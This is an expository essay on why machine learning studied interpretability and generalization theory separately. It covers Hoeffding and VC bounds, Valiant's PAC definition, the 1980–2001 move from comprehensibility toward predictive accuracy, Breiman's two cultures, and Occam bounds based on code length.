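# Interpretability and Generalization Theory: Why Machine Learning Studied Them Separately

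## What a generalization bound claims and what an explanation claims

Interpretability research and generalization theory are branches of machine learning that both study models whose parameters an algorithm has fitted to data. Interpretability researchers try to describe what a trained model computes in terms people can follow. Generalization theorists study why a model fitted to a limited set of examples also works on other examples, and they prove upper bounds on its error. The two fields have developed largely separately since the 1980s. Researchers in both say they want to explain models, but they mean different things by "explain".

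### Sample, distribution and risk

Most of the theory concerns supervised learning, in which an algorithm receives a sample of n inputs, each paired with a correct answer called its label. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives an example in which the inputs are the average homework grades of last year's students and the labels record whether each student passed the final exam. The algorithm uses this sample to choose a rule that predicts who will pass this year. The set of rules it chooses from is its hypothesis class. A very simple class would contain only rules of the form "predict a pass if the grade is above t", one for each threshold t.

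The theory assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one fixed but unknown probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels. The training error is the share of the sample that the chosen rule gets wrong, so it can be computed from the sample. The risk is the rule's expected error on new draws from the same distribution. It is the error that matters in use, but nobody can observe it directly. The generalization gap is the risk minus the training error.

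The gap tends to be positive because the algorithm picked the rule for its success on the sample. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. With enough poor archers, one will probably hit the bull's eye by luck. In the extreme case, the hypothesis class contains every possible function. Suppose a college has 2n students, and an algorithm must predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. Whichever n students are in the sample, some function in the class fits them all, so the training error is zero. That function is no better than chance on the rest of the college, which is at least half the students, so its risk is at least 25%.

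### What a held-out test already provides

The simplest way to learn about the risk is to keep some labelled examples out of training. Suppose a finished classifier gets 6% of 2,000 such examples wrong. Because nobody used these examples to choose the classifier, its mistakes on them behave like flips of a biased coin, and the coin's bias is the risk. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its expected value, then gives

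risk ≤ test error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n test examples. For 95% confidence δ is 0.05, and the square root comes to about 0.027. The test certifies a risk of at most about 8.7%. Nothing in the formula refers to the classifier's inner structure. The calculation is the same for a single threshold on a grade and for a network with a billion parameters.

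The examples do have to be fresh, and a test set is no longer fresh once it has been used to choose a classifier. Seldin describes a researcher who tests one kind of classifier, dislikes the result, trains a neural network instead, and keeps it because it does better on the same test set. The network's score on that test set is then biased. The formula can account for a choice among M candidates by replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ), which widens the margin. On 2,000 examples, the margin rises from 2.7 percentage points to 4.4 with a hundred candidates and to 6.5 with a million.

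### From a test to a bound

Training is selection of this kind on a much larger scale, and it uses the training sample itself to select. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) shows why applying Hoeffding's inequality to that sample fails. For any function fixed in advance, only a small share of the possible samples are misleading. But the learned function depends on the sample, so the inequality does not rule out the possibility that every sample is misleading about the function the algorithm chooses from it.

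The classical remedy is uniform convergence, a proof that, with high probability, one sample is representative for all the functions in the hypothesis class at once. The guarantee therefore covers whichever function the algorithm returns. A generalization bound is a theorem that limits the generalization gap in this way, with high probability over the draw of the training sample. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines it more strictly, requiring the bound to hold for every distribution and every sample size. Such a bound uses no knowledge of the particular task, so it is very general but tends to be loose.

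Counting candidates no longer works when the class is infinite, as it is when the threshold t can take any value. The usual substitute is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For one student with a grade of 60, a threshold of 50 predicts a pass and a threshold of 70 predicts a fail, so the threshold rules can produce both labels. For two students with grades of 40 and 70, a threshold can fail both, pass both, or pass only the student with 70, but no threshold passes only the student with 40. Every other pair also has a labeling that no threshold can produce, so the VC dimension of the threshold rules is 1. For straight lines that divide a plane, it is 3.

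Bounds for a whole class then share a general shape:

risk ≤ training error + a term that grows with complexity and shrinks with sample size

In the VC version that Seldin proves, with d for the VC dimension, the added term is

√( 8 ln( 2((2n)^d + 1) / δ ) / n )

With 2,000 training examples and 95% confidence, this term is 22 percentage points for the threshold rules. Most of that comes from looseness in the proof. If grades are whole marks, there are only about a hundred distinct threshold rules, and counting them gives 4.4 points. At a VC dimension of 30, the term exceeds 100 points, and the bound is vacuous because it allows any error rate. Other bounds measure complexity differently, such as by the size of the weights or the number of bits needed to describe the function in a code fixed beforehand.

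### Why anyone wants a bound as well

These numbers look poor next to a margin of 2.7 points from a held-out test. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) follows the learning theorist Langford in distinguishing test-set bounds, which are tight but require data that cannot also be used for learning, from train-set bounds, which use all the data for both learning and computing the bound but are often loose.

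The most practical reason to accept a loose bound is that it saves data. Labels cost money, and people would usually rather train on extra labels than hold them out. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) makes the same point about safety datasets, which are often so small that holding out a split noticeably weakens training.

A bound can also guide design. If its complexity term contains a measurable quantity, such as the size of the weights, researchers can try to keep that quantity small during training. A held-out score doesn't identify a property of the model to control, since it depends only on the number of mistakes and the number of examples.

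The reason that matters most here is explanation. Nagarajan points out that a held-out result, read as an explanation, amounts to the claim that the model does well on unseen data because it did well on other unseen data. What needs explaining is how training on one sample produced a function that also suits a second sample which played no part in it. He proposes a rule for such explanations: whoever explains the success should use no more information than the learning algorithm had. (By the end of the thesis he doubts his own rule.)

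On this view, a bound can be useful without being numerically tight, but it should at least track the real gap, for example by shrinking as the training set grows and widening as the labels get noisier. Many bounds don't do even that. One of the simplest standard bounds adds a term of order √(p/m) for a network with p parameters and m training examples, so it is vacuous whenever the parameters outnumber the examples. Modern networks usually have more parameters than training examples and still generalize well, although the same networks can also fit completely random labels.

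### What an explanation claims

In interpretability research, an explanation is a description of a model or one of its outputs, meant for a person to understand and use. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it matches what the model computes. Its comprehensibility is how well people can predict, apply or correct the model after studying it. Neither guarantees the other. A complete printout of a network's weights is perfectly faithful, but no one can understand it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) cites an example of the opposite failure, a system in which one model chooses actions in a game and a second model explains the strategy in words. The second model learned from human players' explanations, so its output can sound plausible without describing how the first model decides.

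Explanations come in three main kinds. The first is a model that is readable by design, such as a short list of rules, a small decision tree or the grade threshold above. Lipton's strict test for this kind is that a person should be able to take the input and the parameters and work through every step of the prediction in reasonable time. The type of model does very little to determine whether it passes. A linear model with an enormous number of inputs fails, as does a very deep tree, while a compact neural network might do better than either. Even readable parameters can be misleading. In a linear model of flu risk, the coefficient for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

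Other methods explain a model after training, without changing it. A saliency map marks the parts of an image where a change would most affect the output. A surrogate is a simpler model that stands in for the original, often only near one input. These methods appeal in large part because the original model keeps all its accuracy, but whether each explanation is faithful to the model is an open question. Lipton notes that changing a single pixel can make a saliency map look very different, and that the field had no rigorous standard for when a map is correct.

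The remaining kind of explanation is a mechanism, which consists of a network's internal variables and the steps by which they produce its output. The part of the network that carries out those steps is called a circuit. Lipton divides the field into transparent models and after-the-fact explanations, but mechanisms don't fit neatly into either category. Researchers look for them after training, in networks that nobody designed to be readable, yet a mechanism is supposed to be the network's actual computation, not just a plausible description of it. Researchers can test this claim by altering an internal variable and checking whether the output changes as the proposed mechanism predicts.

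### Three questions behind one word

Explaining a model can mean saying why it gave a particular output, what the network computes in general, or why training produced a network that generalizes. An example from Lipton shows how much these answers can differ. If the only orange objects in a collection of photographs are basketballs, an image classifier trained on the collection might learn to call every orange object a basketball, and it would still score well on held-out photographs from the same collection.

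If a classifier labels a photograph "basketball" and a saliency map marks an orange patch in the middle, the patch is a reasonable explanation of that output. It does not show whether a round shape also counts toward the label, or how the classifier would label a photograph of a brown ball.

Suppose someone traces the network's internal steps and establishes that its answer depends only on the amount of orange in the picture. This describes the whole function, so anyone who knows it can predict every output. But it doesn't give the error rate, which also depends on the distribution of photographs. The colour rule has low risk only because basketballs are the only orange things in these photographs. The finding also doesn't explain why training produced this rule, when a memorized list of the training images would have fitted the sample just as well.

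A bound has the opposite gap, because it does not identify the rule a model uses. Suppose the hypothesis class contains threshold rules on several image features, including the amount of orange and the roundness of the main object. A VC bound depends on the training error, the sample size and the class, so a colour rule and a roundness rule receive the same guarantee if they make equally many mistakes in training. As Nagarajan notes, results of this type also usually show only that networks with a certain property generalize, and leave the question of why training produces such networks to optimization theory.

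For a classifier this simple, one description could both explain what it does and support a generalization bound, provided that someone fixed the class of rules before seeing the data. The rule "call it a basketball if there is more than this much orange" is easy to understand, and it belongs to a class of VC dimension 1. A large network doesn't come with a simple rule that describes what it does.

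### When the distribution changes

Every guarantee above, including the held-out test, assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. Under distribution shift, that assumption fails. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and applied to Twitter, where accuracy can change dramatically even though both are in English. Standard bounds stop applying under shift because their proofs rely on the assumption from the first step. The basketball classifier can therefore have a valid guarantee for photographs from its original distribution and still fail on photographs of a fruit stall.

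Much of the demand for explanations arises because models are used under conditions that differ from those of the test. Lipton argues that if trust in a model meant only confidence in its accuracy, an accurate model would already deserve trust and interpretability would serve no purpose. He describes a model by Caruana and colleagues that predicted the probability of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was presumably real in the records, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needs urgent care, those patients might lose the treatment that had kept their risk low. Yet using the pattern would improve the model's score on a held-out test from the same records. A doctor who could read the rule about asthma would have grounds to object to it, but could not learn from it what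 the model's error rate would be once treatment changed.

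## How prediction displaced comprehensibility as the measure of learning, 1980–2001

In the early 1980s, leading machine learning researchers thought a learning program should produce results people could read. By 2001, most of the field judged learning programs by their error on new examples, and readability had become optional. Researchers disagreed about what should count as learning, and they found error rates much easier to compare than explanations.

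### Readable results as a requirement

Ryszard Michalski, who built programs that learned rules from examples, explicitly required those rules to be readable. *A theory and methodology of inductive learning* (Michalski, 1983) treated learning as a search through a space of symbolic descriptions. A program starts from a teacher's examples of a concept and applies inference rules to generate candidate descriptions.

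Under Michalski's comprehensibility postulate, a program's results should be symbolic descriptions similar in meaning and structure to those a human expert might produce from the same observations. A person should be able to grasp each component as a single chunk of information and put it directly into natural language. The description should also relate quantitative and qualitative concepts to each other. A reader can use the postulate to reject a result, but it doesn't provide a score for comparing two programs.

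The demand was partly practical, because people had to maintain the if-then rules in which expert systems stored specialists' knowledge. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues recall in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* that William Clancey criticized the medical expert system MYCIN in the early 1980s because he doubted that a loosely structured set of such rules was enough to let people other than the original author modify them, justify them or teach from them. By the end of the decade, several commercial expert-system packages included programs that learned rules from examples, and unreadable rules would have been hard to maintain.

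In 1988 the British AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning, which Muggleton and colleagues state as follows:

- **Weak:** the program's predictive performance improves as it receives more data.
- **Strong:** the program meets the weak criterion and also provides its hypotheses in symbolic form.
- **Ultra-strong:** the program meets the strong criterion and also teaches its hypothesis to a human, whose performance then exceeds that of a human who studied only the training data.

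A neural network that predicts exam results better with more student records meets the weak criterion. A program that also prints its rule, such as "pass if the homework average is above 50", meets the strong one. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, the printed rule would have to help a teacher predict better than a teacher who had studied only the records. A rule this simple might fail, because a teacher could find it in the records alone. A program can also meet the strong criterion and be hard to read, since a logic program of ten thousand lines is still symbolic.

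### Learning from one example by proof

In the late 1980s, researchers still studied very different kinds of learning within one field. Dietterich's *Machine Learning*, a survey for a 1990 annual review, listed both explanation-based learning and theoretical work that followed from Leslie Valiant's mathematical definition of learning among the areas of substantial recent progress.

Explanation-based learning needs only one example, but it also needs background knowledge, called a domain theory. The program uses this knowledge to prove that the example belongs to the concept it is learning, then examines the proof to find which features of the example mattered.

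Dietterich illustrates the method with a program that has to solve 7 = 2 × y. Its domain theory allows it to swap the sides of an equation and to divide both sides by anything other than zero. An equation counts as solved when y stands alone on one side and the other side contains only constants. The program swaps the sides, checks that 2 is not zero, divides to get y = 7/2, and checks that 7/2 contains only constants. The record of these steps is a proof that the answer is correct.

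The program then removes the facts specific to the numbers 7 and 2 and keeps the general rules it applied. The result is a new rule that, for any constant a and any nonzero constant b, the solution of a = b × y is y = a/b. Because the rule is deduced, it holds for every such equation if the domain theory is correct, and no sample of equations is necessary.

The explanation of the example therefore determined how far the result generalized. This explanation was a formal proof for the program's own use. Muggleton and colleagues point out that such proofs can be far from anything a person would find explanatory, so these systems also fail Michie's ultra-strong test. Dietterich classified the method as speed-up learning, because the program could already have derived the rule from its domain theory and learning only made the conclusion quicker to reach.

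The method's main weakness was its dependence on a domain theory. Dietterich describes a medical learning program, ODYSSEUS, that watched a physician interview a patient and tried to explain each question. When the physician asked about visual problems while investigating meningitis, the program could build only part of a proof, so it guessed that sensitivity to light is evidence for acute meningitis. This guess did not follow from the domain theory, and the program had to check it against earlier cases or with the physician. Where their background knowledge was incomplete, these systems needed evidence from data, like any other learner.

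### Valiant's definition

Valiant's definition, published in 1984 in *A Theory of the Learnable*, addressed a difficulty that Dietterich describes. A program that generalizes from examples goes beyond its evidence, so it can never guarantee that its conclusion is correct. Without a weaker guarantee, researchers had no clear standard for judging whether such a program had succeeded.

Valiant relaxed the guarantee in two ways. The learned rule may be wrong on a small share ε of new cases, and the program may have a small probability δ of failing to find even such a rule. The training examples and the new cases must come from the same distribution. A program that meets the definition is probably approximately correct, or PAC. Valiant also considered whether a program could find the rule in a reasonable amount of computing time.

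For a finite hypothesis class H, the number of examples needed follows from a short argument. Take a rule whose error is greater than ε. The probability that it agrees with one random training example is at most 1 − ε, and the probability that it agrees with n of them is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. There are at most |H| such rules, so the probability that any of them survives all n examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)ⁿ. This falls to δ or below when

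n ≥ (1/ε) × ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) )

With that many examples, any rule in the class that fits them all is probably approximately correct. Suppose each case has ten yes-or-no features, and a rule may require a feature, forbid it or ignore it. There are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, such rules, so 280 examples are enough for an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence. If the class contains every possible function of the ten features, the formula requires more than 14,000 examples for the same error and confidence, although only 1,024 different cases exist.

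Rules in the small class are easy to read, and Michalski could have accepted them. But the calculation depends only on the number of rules, not on their readability. The formula gives an equally strong guarantee for weighted sums of the ten features with a cut-off, which are often harder to follow, once the program has about 1,450 examples.

Dietterich called Valiant's definition "a major breakthrough" because it provided a standard for comparing programs that learn from examples. He proposed judging speed-up learning by the gain in efficiency and learning from examples by the correctness of the result, neither of which measures whether a person understands the result.

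Elsewhere in the survey, Dietterich explains that researchers combined different kinds of rules mainly to obtain more compact hypotheses, which they expected to predict better. He also reports that neural networks matched or slightly outperformed ID3, a program that learns decision trees, on unseen examples. He lists two major disadvantages of neural networks, the computation needed for training and the need to choose the number of internal units, but doesn't list the difficulty of interpreting them.

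Yet one of his examples shows a benefit of readable results that no accuracy test can provide. A program called Fringe learned a decision tree for a large artificial formula and classified every new test example correctly. The test could show only that errors were rare, but researchers then inspected the tree and found that it was completely correct.

### Performance becomes the definition

Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning* gave the definition that many students of the subject still learn first: a program learns from experience E, with respect to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at those tasks, as measured by P, improves with E. This is close to Michie's weak criterion, and it doesn't require the program to express what it has learned in symbolic form or teach it to people.

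Mitchell had helped to develop explanation-based learning, which his textbook covers, so he was not opposed to explanation. His definition does not specify the performance measure P, which could in principle be the score of a person who has studied the program's output. But Muggleton and colleagues cite the definition as typical of a decade in which definitions relied on predictive accuracy alone, and that is a fair account of how people used it.

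The range of problems was also narrowing. Langley (1997) complained in *Machine Learning for Intelligent Systems* that recent work concentrated on simple classification and on learning simple reactive behaviors, and that the field had moved away from AI's original aim of building complete intelligent agents. He cited work on planning, language and vision as exceptions. A classifier can be useful if it returns only the right label, but a planning system also has to combine what it learns with other knowledge. Narrowing the range of tasks therefore removed one reason to care about the form of what a system learned.

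Mitchell (2026) later described the period more favorably in *The History of Machine Learning*, recalling the creativity and diversity of the 1980s, followed by the integration of statistics and probability into the field in the 1990s and early 2000s. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the field gained a common mathematical basis while many of its earlier questions became marginal.

### Vapnik: imitate the rule or identify it

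Part of that mathematical basis came from outside AI. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, after whom the VC dimension is named, had studied pattern recognition since the early 1960s. *A statistical perspective on data mining*, from 1997, describes classical statistics, Vapnik's theory and the computational theory that followed Valiant as three approaches that had developed largely independently. Vapnik regarded Valiant's theory as a step backward from results he and Chervonenkis had published in the 1970s.

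Vapnik, in *Problems of Empirical Inference Science*, a set of lecture slides, contrasts two goals. Classical statistics tries to identify the unknown function that produced the data, while VC theory tries only to imitate it. If α̂ stands for the parameters that a method estimates from the data and α₀ for those of the target function, the goals are

identification: ‖α̂ − α₀‖ ≤ ε

imitation: R(α̂) − R(α₀) ≤ ε

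where R is the risk. Identification requires nearly the right parameters. Imitation requires only that the estimated function predict nearly as well as the target, which in VC theory is the best function in the class.

Suppose a school records a homework average and a quiz average for each student, and the two numbers are always equal. If only homework affects the exam result, a rule that uses only quizzes will predict the result just as well as the true rule, even though it identifies the wrong cause. If the school later drops homework but keeps the quizzes, the quiz rule's predictions will no longer be reliable.

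Vapnik preferred imitation because identification requires estimating a very large number of coefficients when there are many variables. If approximating a smooth function of one variable takes N terms, approximating a similar function of d variables takes Nᵈ. With ten terms and twenty variables, there would be 10²⁰ coefficients to estimate, but a bound on risk doesn't require estimating each one.

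In an interview in the later 2000s, Vapnik argued that in a complex world one should give up explainability, the main goal of classical science, to predict better. His evidence was a problem known as "forest", which has relatively few variables. Methods reached 85% to 87% accuracy with 15,000 training examples and 98% with 500,000. He concluded that a good rule for this problem could not be simple.

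The figures come from a single problem and show only that the methods needed far more than 15,000 examples to find a good rule. A short description of that rule could still exist. A researcher could also give up on identifying nature's rule and still insist on understanding the rule that the program learned, since a rule can be readable even when it names the wrong cause, as the quiz rule does.

### Breiman's two cultures

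The statistician Leo Breiman made the case for prediction to other statisticians in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). In what he called the data-modeling culture, statisticians assume a form for the process that produced the data, such as a linear equation with random noise, estimate its parameters, and draw conclusions from them. Members of the algorithmic culture treat the process as unknown, look for a function that predicts its output, and judge that function by its accuracy on new data. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data-modeling culture. Most members of the algorithmic culture worked in other fields, including computer science, so his essay described a change that had already happened outside statistics.

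Breiman objected that the readable conclusions drawn from data models might be false. If a model describes a process badly, its parameters reveal little about that process. Several models may also fit the data equally well but describe the process differently. In his example, choosing the best five of thirty variables for a linear equation means choosing among about 140,000 combinations, and several may have almost the same error. Each equation is easy to read, but the data don't show which one is correct.

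Leo Breiman thought that accuracy and simplicity usually conflict. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, his own method of combining the votes of many trees, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

But Breiman did not dismiss the wish to understand data, writing that "the goal is not interpretability, but accurate information." In a study of survival among 155 hepatitis patients, a standard regression had an error rate of 17.4% and a random forest 12.3%. He then scrambled the values of one variable at a time and measured how much worse the forest predicted. The variables that mattered most on this test differed from the important ones in the regression. He considered the forest's result more trustworthy because the forest predicted better. But as the quiz example shows, a variable can be important to an accurate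 model without being a cause.

The journal published four replies with the essay:

- David Cox preferred to begin with a scientific question rather than with a data set. He added that people often need predictions for conditions quite different from those in which the data arose, such as the effect of a change in medical practice. This is the problem of distribution shift.
- Bradley Efron thought that Breiman overstated the role of prediction. For Efron, the point of science was to open black boxes and understand what is inside them.
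- Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring, was sympathetic to the algorithmic approach but doubted that readable models had to lose. He predicted that if Breiman saw the score of Hoadley's best readable model, he could beat it with a random forest, and that Hoadley's team could then improve their model and beat the forest.
- Emanuel Parzen welcomed much of the argument but held that statistics had many cultures, not two.

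Cox's objection to using accuracy as the only measure is the most serious, because it applies even when the accuracy figure is correct. Hoadley's objection is an empirical claim about how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model, which can vary from problem to problem.

The philosophical disagreement continued after Breiman. In *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, Hooker and Hooker (2018) use the term "naked prediction" for prediction that need not follow from an interpreted model, and ask why science should not accept it as its only basis.

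### Did accuracy win because it was easy to measure?

Muggleton and colleagues argue that the whole shift happened because predictive accuracy was easy to measure and comprehensibility was not. In their account, the definitions of the 1990s therefore kept only accuracy, which favored statistical methods over symbolic ones. They have a stake in this explanation, since they work on inductive logic programming, a symbolic method that learns logical rules, and their paper proposes a measure of comprehensibility.

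Part of the claim is well supported. Michalski's postulate included no score, and Dietterich welcomed Valiant's definition because it gave researchers a standard of comparison. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) connects the preference for measurable results to funding. Using interviews and computational analyses, it traces the change to the late 1980s, after funders disappointed with AI had cut their support. The US government then steered research toward measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest. Under the new system, called benchmarking, research groups competed to improve predictive accuracy on shared data sets. The scores gave funders clear signs of progress and helped newcomers see what counted as a contribution.

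Researchers could have measured comprehensibility in 1988, when Michie proposed his ultra-strong criterion. The criterion describes an experiment that compares how well people perform on new cases after studying either the program's output or only the training data. Muggleton and colleagues found no documented attempt to apply it before their own trials with human participants, some three decades later. They identify the lack of a working definition of comprehension as the obstacle. But their own definition, the average accuracy with which people classify new cases after briefly studying a program, uses nothing that was unavailable in 1988.

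A better explanation is that accuracy was much easier to measure than comprehensibility, though both could be measured. Once a labelled test set exists, anyone can score a new program on it in minutes and get the same number as everyone else. Each test of comprehensibility needs new participants, and the result depends on what they already know. A research group that changes its program every day can't run such a trial for each version. Accuracy was therefore a much more practical basis for competition.

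Other accounts suggest that more changed than the choice of measure. In an unpublished draft, *The Formation of the Statistical Learning Paradigm* (2023), the statistician Cosma Shalizi dates the formation of modern machine learning to between about 1985 and 2000, and writes that current researchers would no longer understand many of the field's earlier efforts. Cristianini likewise describes AI's move to data-driven methods as a paradigm shift in Thomas Kuhn's sense, in which a field replaces its basic assumptions and values. If they are right, researchers also came to see learning as a different problem.

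Generality was part of the new problem's appeal. In *A Useful Biased Estimator*, a review of Vapnik's 1995 book, Shalizi notes that Vapnik's setting covers learning concepts, estimating regression coefficients and many other tasks. A researcher could prove one theorem about risk and apply it to all of them. Explanation-based learning needed a separate domain theory for each subject, and its methods worked poorly where that theory was incomplete or wrong. These limitations would have been a disadvantage even if comprehensibility had been as easy to measure as accuracy.

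Langley's writings suggest that the field's own standards had unintended effects. He encouraged the experimental approach in a 1988 editorial, *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, but in 1997 he objected to the narrow range of tasks that researchers studied. He returned to the field's development in *The changing science of machine learning* (2011). Classification is especially easy to test because each answer is either right or wrong, though experiments don't have to favor it.

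Accuracy worked well as a common standard because it could be measured, but that alone doesn't explain why statistical methods scored well on it. Research on readable rules continued on a smaller scale. In inductive logic programming, researchers still used Michie's strong criterion, which required programs to state what they had learned in symbols.

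## Simplicity as a short code and simplicity as ease of understanding

After accuracy became the common standard, theorists and the remaining advocates of readable rules still preferred simple models. Both could appeal to Occam's razor, the maxim that one should choose the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. But they meant different things by "simple". In generalization theory, a function is simple if it has a short description in a code chosen before the training data is seen, whereas a doctor or a bank clerk would call a model simple if it is easy to understand. A short list of rules usually meets both definitions, so the difference is easy to overlook.

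### A bound from code length

In 1987 Anselm Blumer and three colleagues proved in *Occam's Razor* that a program will predict well if it finds a sufficiently short rule that fits all its training data. Wilson's *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) gives a more general version that allows training errors and follows from Hoeffding's inequality in a few steps.

Take one function h, fixed before anyone draws the sample of n examples. As in the calculation for a held-out test, there is a probability of at most δₕ that its risk exceeds its training error by more than

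ε = √( ln(1/δₕ) / 2n )

Uniform convergence requires the inequality to hold for all the functions at once. By the union bound, the probability that it fails for at least one function is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities δₕ. With M functions, one could allow each an equal share δ/M of the total failure probability δ, which gives the ln(M/δ) that appeared earlier for a choice among M candidates.

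The shares don't have to be equal. If the code describes h in L(h) bits, let δₕ = δ × 2^(−L(h)), so that functions with shorter descriptions get larger shares. These shares add up to at most δ as long as no codeword is the beginning of another. To see why, imagine tossing a fair coin to generate random bits. The probability that the bits begin with a particular codeword of length L is 2^(−L). Since no codeword begins another, the bits can begin with at most one of them, so these probabilities add up to at most 1.

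Putting this share into the formula for ε gives the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the code satisfies

risk ≤ training error + √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The class can even be infinite, provided each function has a finite description. Wilson stresses that the code does not have to reflect how the data arose. The bound still holds if the code is badly chosen, though it will be loose. But the code must be chosen before seeing the data, because otherwise one could assign a one-bit code to whichever function the algorithm chose.

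### Five rules and a million weights

Suppose a school has records of 10,000 students and a list of 200 yes-or-no conditions, such as "homework average above 50". A program chooses five rules, each of which names a condition and predicts a pass or a fail. The first rule whose condition holds decides the case, and a default prediction covers everyone else. Each condition costs log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and each of the six predictions costs one bit, for a total of about 44 bits. At 95% confidence, the Occam bound adds

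√( (44.2 × 0.693 + 3.00) / 20,000 ) ≈ 0.041

If the list gets 6% of the training cases wrong, its risk is at most about 10.1%, a margin of 4.1 points. If the list were tested on 10,000 other students, the margin would be only 1.2 points. The other 2.9 points are needed because the list was chosen from some 20 trillion possible lists.

This code covers only lists of exactly five rules. If lengths can vary, the description also has to show where it ends. Wilson's general allowance for this adds 2 ln C to the numerator for a description of C bits, which raises the added term to about 0.045.

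A neural network with a million weights, stored at 32 bits each, takes 32 million bits to describe. With the same 10,000 examples, the added term is about 33, so the bound on the error rate is more than 3,300%. Even with no training errors, the bound becomes vacuous when the added term reaches 1, which happens at about 28,850 bits, enough for only about 900 weights. The raw weights may not be the shortest description of a trained network, but finding a much shorter one takes further work.

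### Why a short code limits luck

In his lecture slides, Yaser Abu-Mostafa explains the argument with a confidence trick. Every week for five weeks, someone receives a letter that correctly predicts the result of a football game. The sender then asks for $50 for the next prediction. The recipient doesn't know that the sender began with 32 people and covered every possible sequence of five results, so one of them was certain to receive five correct predictions.

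Identifying which of the 32 people had the perfect record takes five bits, and the record itself consists of five win-or-lose results. Because the description of the lucky forecaster is as long as the data it fits, the fit is no evidence of skill. If the sender had written to only one person, the chance of getting all five predictions right by luck would have been 1 in 32. Abu-Mostafa therefore takes "simple" to mean one of few, and adds that "better" refers to performance on new data, not elegance.

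Cosma Shalizi goes further in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), accepting the theorem but arguing that simple rules get good guarantees only because there are few of them. He numbers all possible programs and keeps only those whose serial number is m^(m^m) for some prime m no larger than n, the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, this leaves 1,229 programs. Most are extremely long, since the serial number is about 7.6 trillion when m is 3 and has 2,185 digits when m is 5. Yet if one of them fits all 10,000 examples, the argument behind Valiant's sample-size formula gives 95% confidence that its error is at most about 0.1%.

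This is consistent with the Occam bound, because 11 bits are enough to pick out one of 1,229 programs. Once the class is fixed, a short code can identify even an enormous program, and the bound depends on the length of that code. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) makes the same point about classes in general. Under the usual definitions, simple functions are few, so a class of them is small. But a small class can also consist entirely of complicated functions, and the same guarantees hold. The paper credits the computer scientist Judea Pearl with observing in 1978 that the simplicity of the individual functions was "only incidental" to such arguments.

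### Where the two meanings separate

A short code can describe a function that nobody can follow. Suppose the agreed code includes a standard encryption program. Each function encrypts a student's record with a 40-bit key and predicts a pass if the first bit of the result is 1. Specifying the key takes 40 bits, so the function gets a slightly better guarantee than the five rules, with an added term of 0.039. But even someone who knows the key has to run the cipher to find out which students the function predicts will pass.

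Such a function would also be useless for predicting exams. The best of the trillion or so keys would probably still get about 46% of the training cases wrong, and the bound would correctly guarantee that its error on new students is not much higher. A short code limits the generalization gap, so the risk is low only if the training error is also low.

A long description can be easy to read. Consider a table that lists 30,000 towns alphabetically, with a yes or no beside each to show whether a parcel will arrive the next day. At one bit per town, the table takes 30,000 bits, and with 10,000 training examples the bound is vacuous. Yet anyone who can use an alphabetical list can find the prediction for a town and correct it if it is wrong. Few people could memorize the table, so whether it counts as comprehensible depends partly on whether they can consult it.

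The same function can also be short in one code and long in another. Take the rule "pass if at least six of the ten homework assignments are complete". If the code contains only rules of the form "at least k of the ten", this rule takes about 3.3 bits. If the code can only list combinations of assignments that are each enough to pass, the rule becomes a list of 210 combinations of six and takes about 1,620 bits. With 10,000 examples, the added term is 0.016 in the counting code and 0.24 in the other, though the predictions and the risk are the same. The counting version is also far easier to read, but a reader could translate the long list into the short sentence without changing the function.

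Counting parameters doesn't avoid the problem. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have one parameter but an infinite VC dimension. With a precise enough α, the curve can match any pattern of positive and negative values at any number of suitably placed points. The code-length bound reflects this flexibility, because fitting every possible yes-or-no labeling of n points requires 2ⁿ different values of α, and some of those values take at least n bits to specify. But the length still depends on the chosen code.

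### Domingos separates the razors

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, argued in the late 1990s that people were confusing two principles. The first is that if two models have the same generalization error, the simpler is preferable because simplicity is desirable in itself. He considered this essentially correct, but thought it was really a preference for comprehensible models. The second is that if two models have the same training error, the simpler will probably have the lower generalization error. He rejected this both as a universal principle and as a practical heuristic.

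Domingos's 1998 conference talk on the claim drew yelling from a usually calm audience of data miners, according to a recollection in Abbott Analytics' *In Praise of Simpler Models* (2006). He set out the full argument in a 1999 article.

Experiments with decision trees had already cast doubt on the link between simplicity and accuracy. Murphy and Pazzani (1994) compared trees of different sizes that all fitted the same training data perfectly. On several artificial problems, the smallest trees predicted less accurately than slightly larger ones. But Geoffrey Webb, in a paper section titled *Previous Experimental Evidence Against the Occam Thesis*, adds that a preference for small trees worked well when the concept to be learned had a simple description and badly when it had a complex one.

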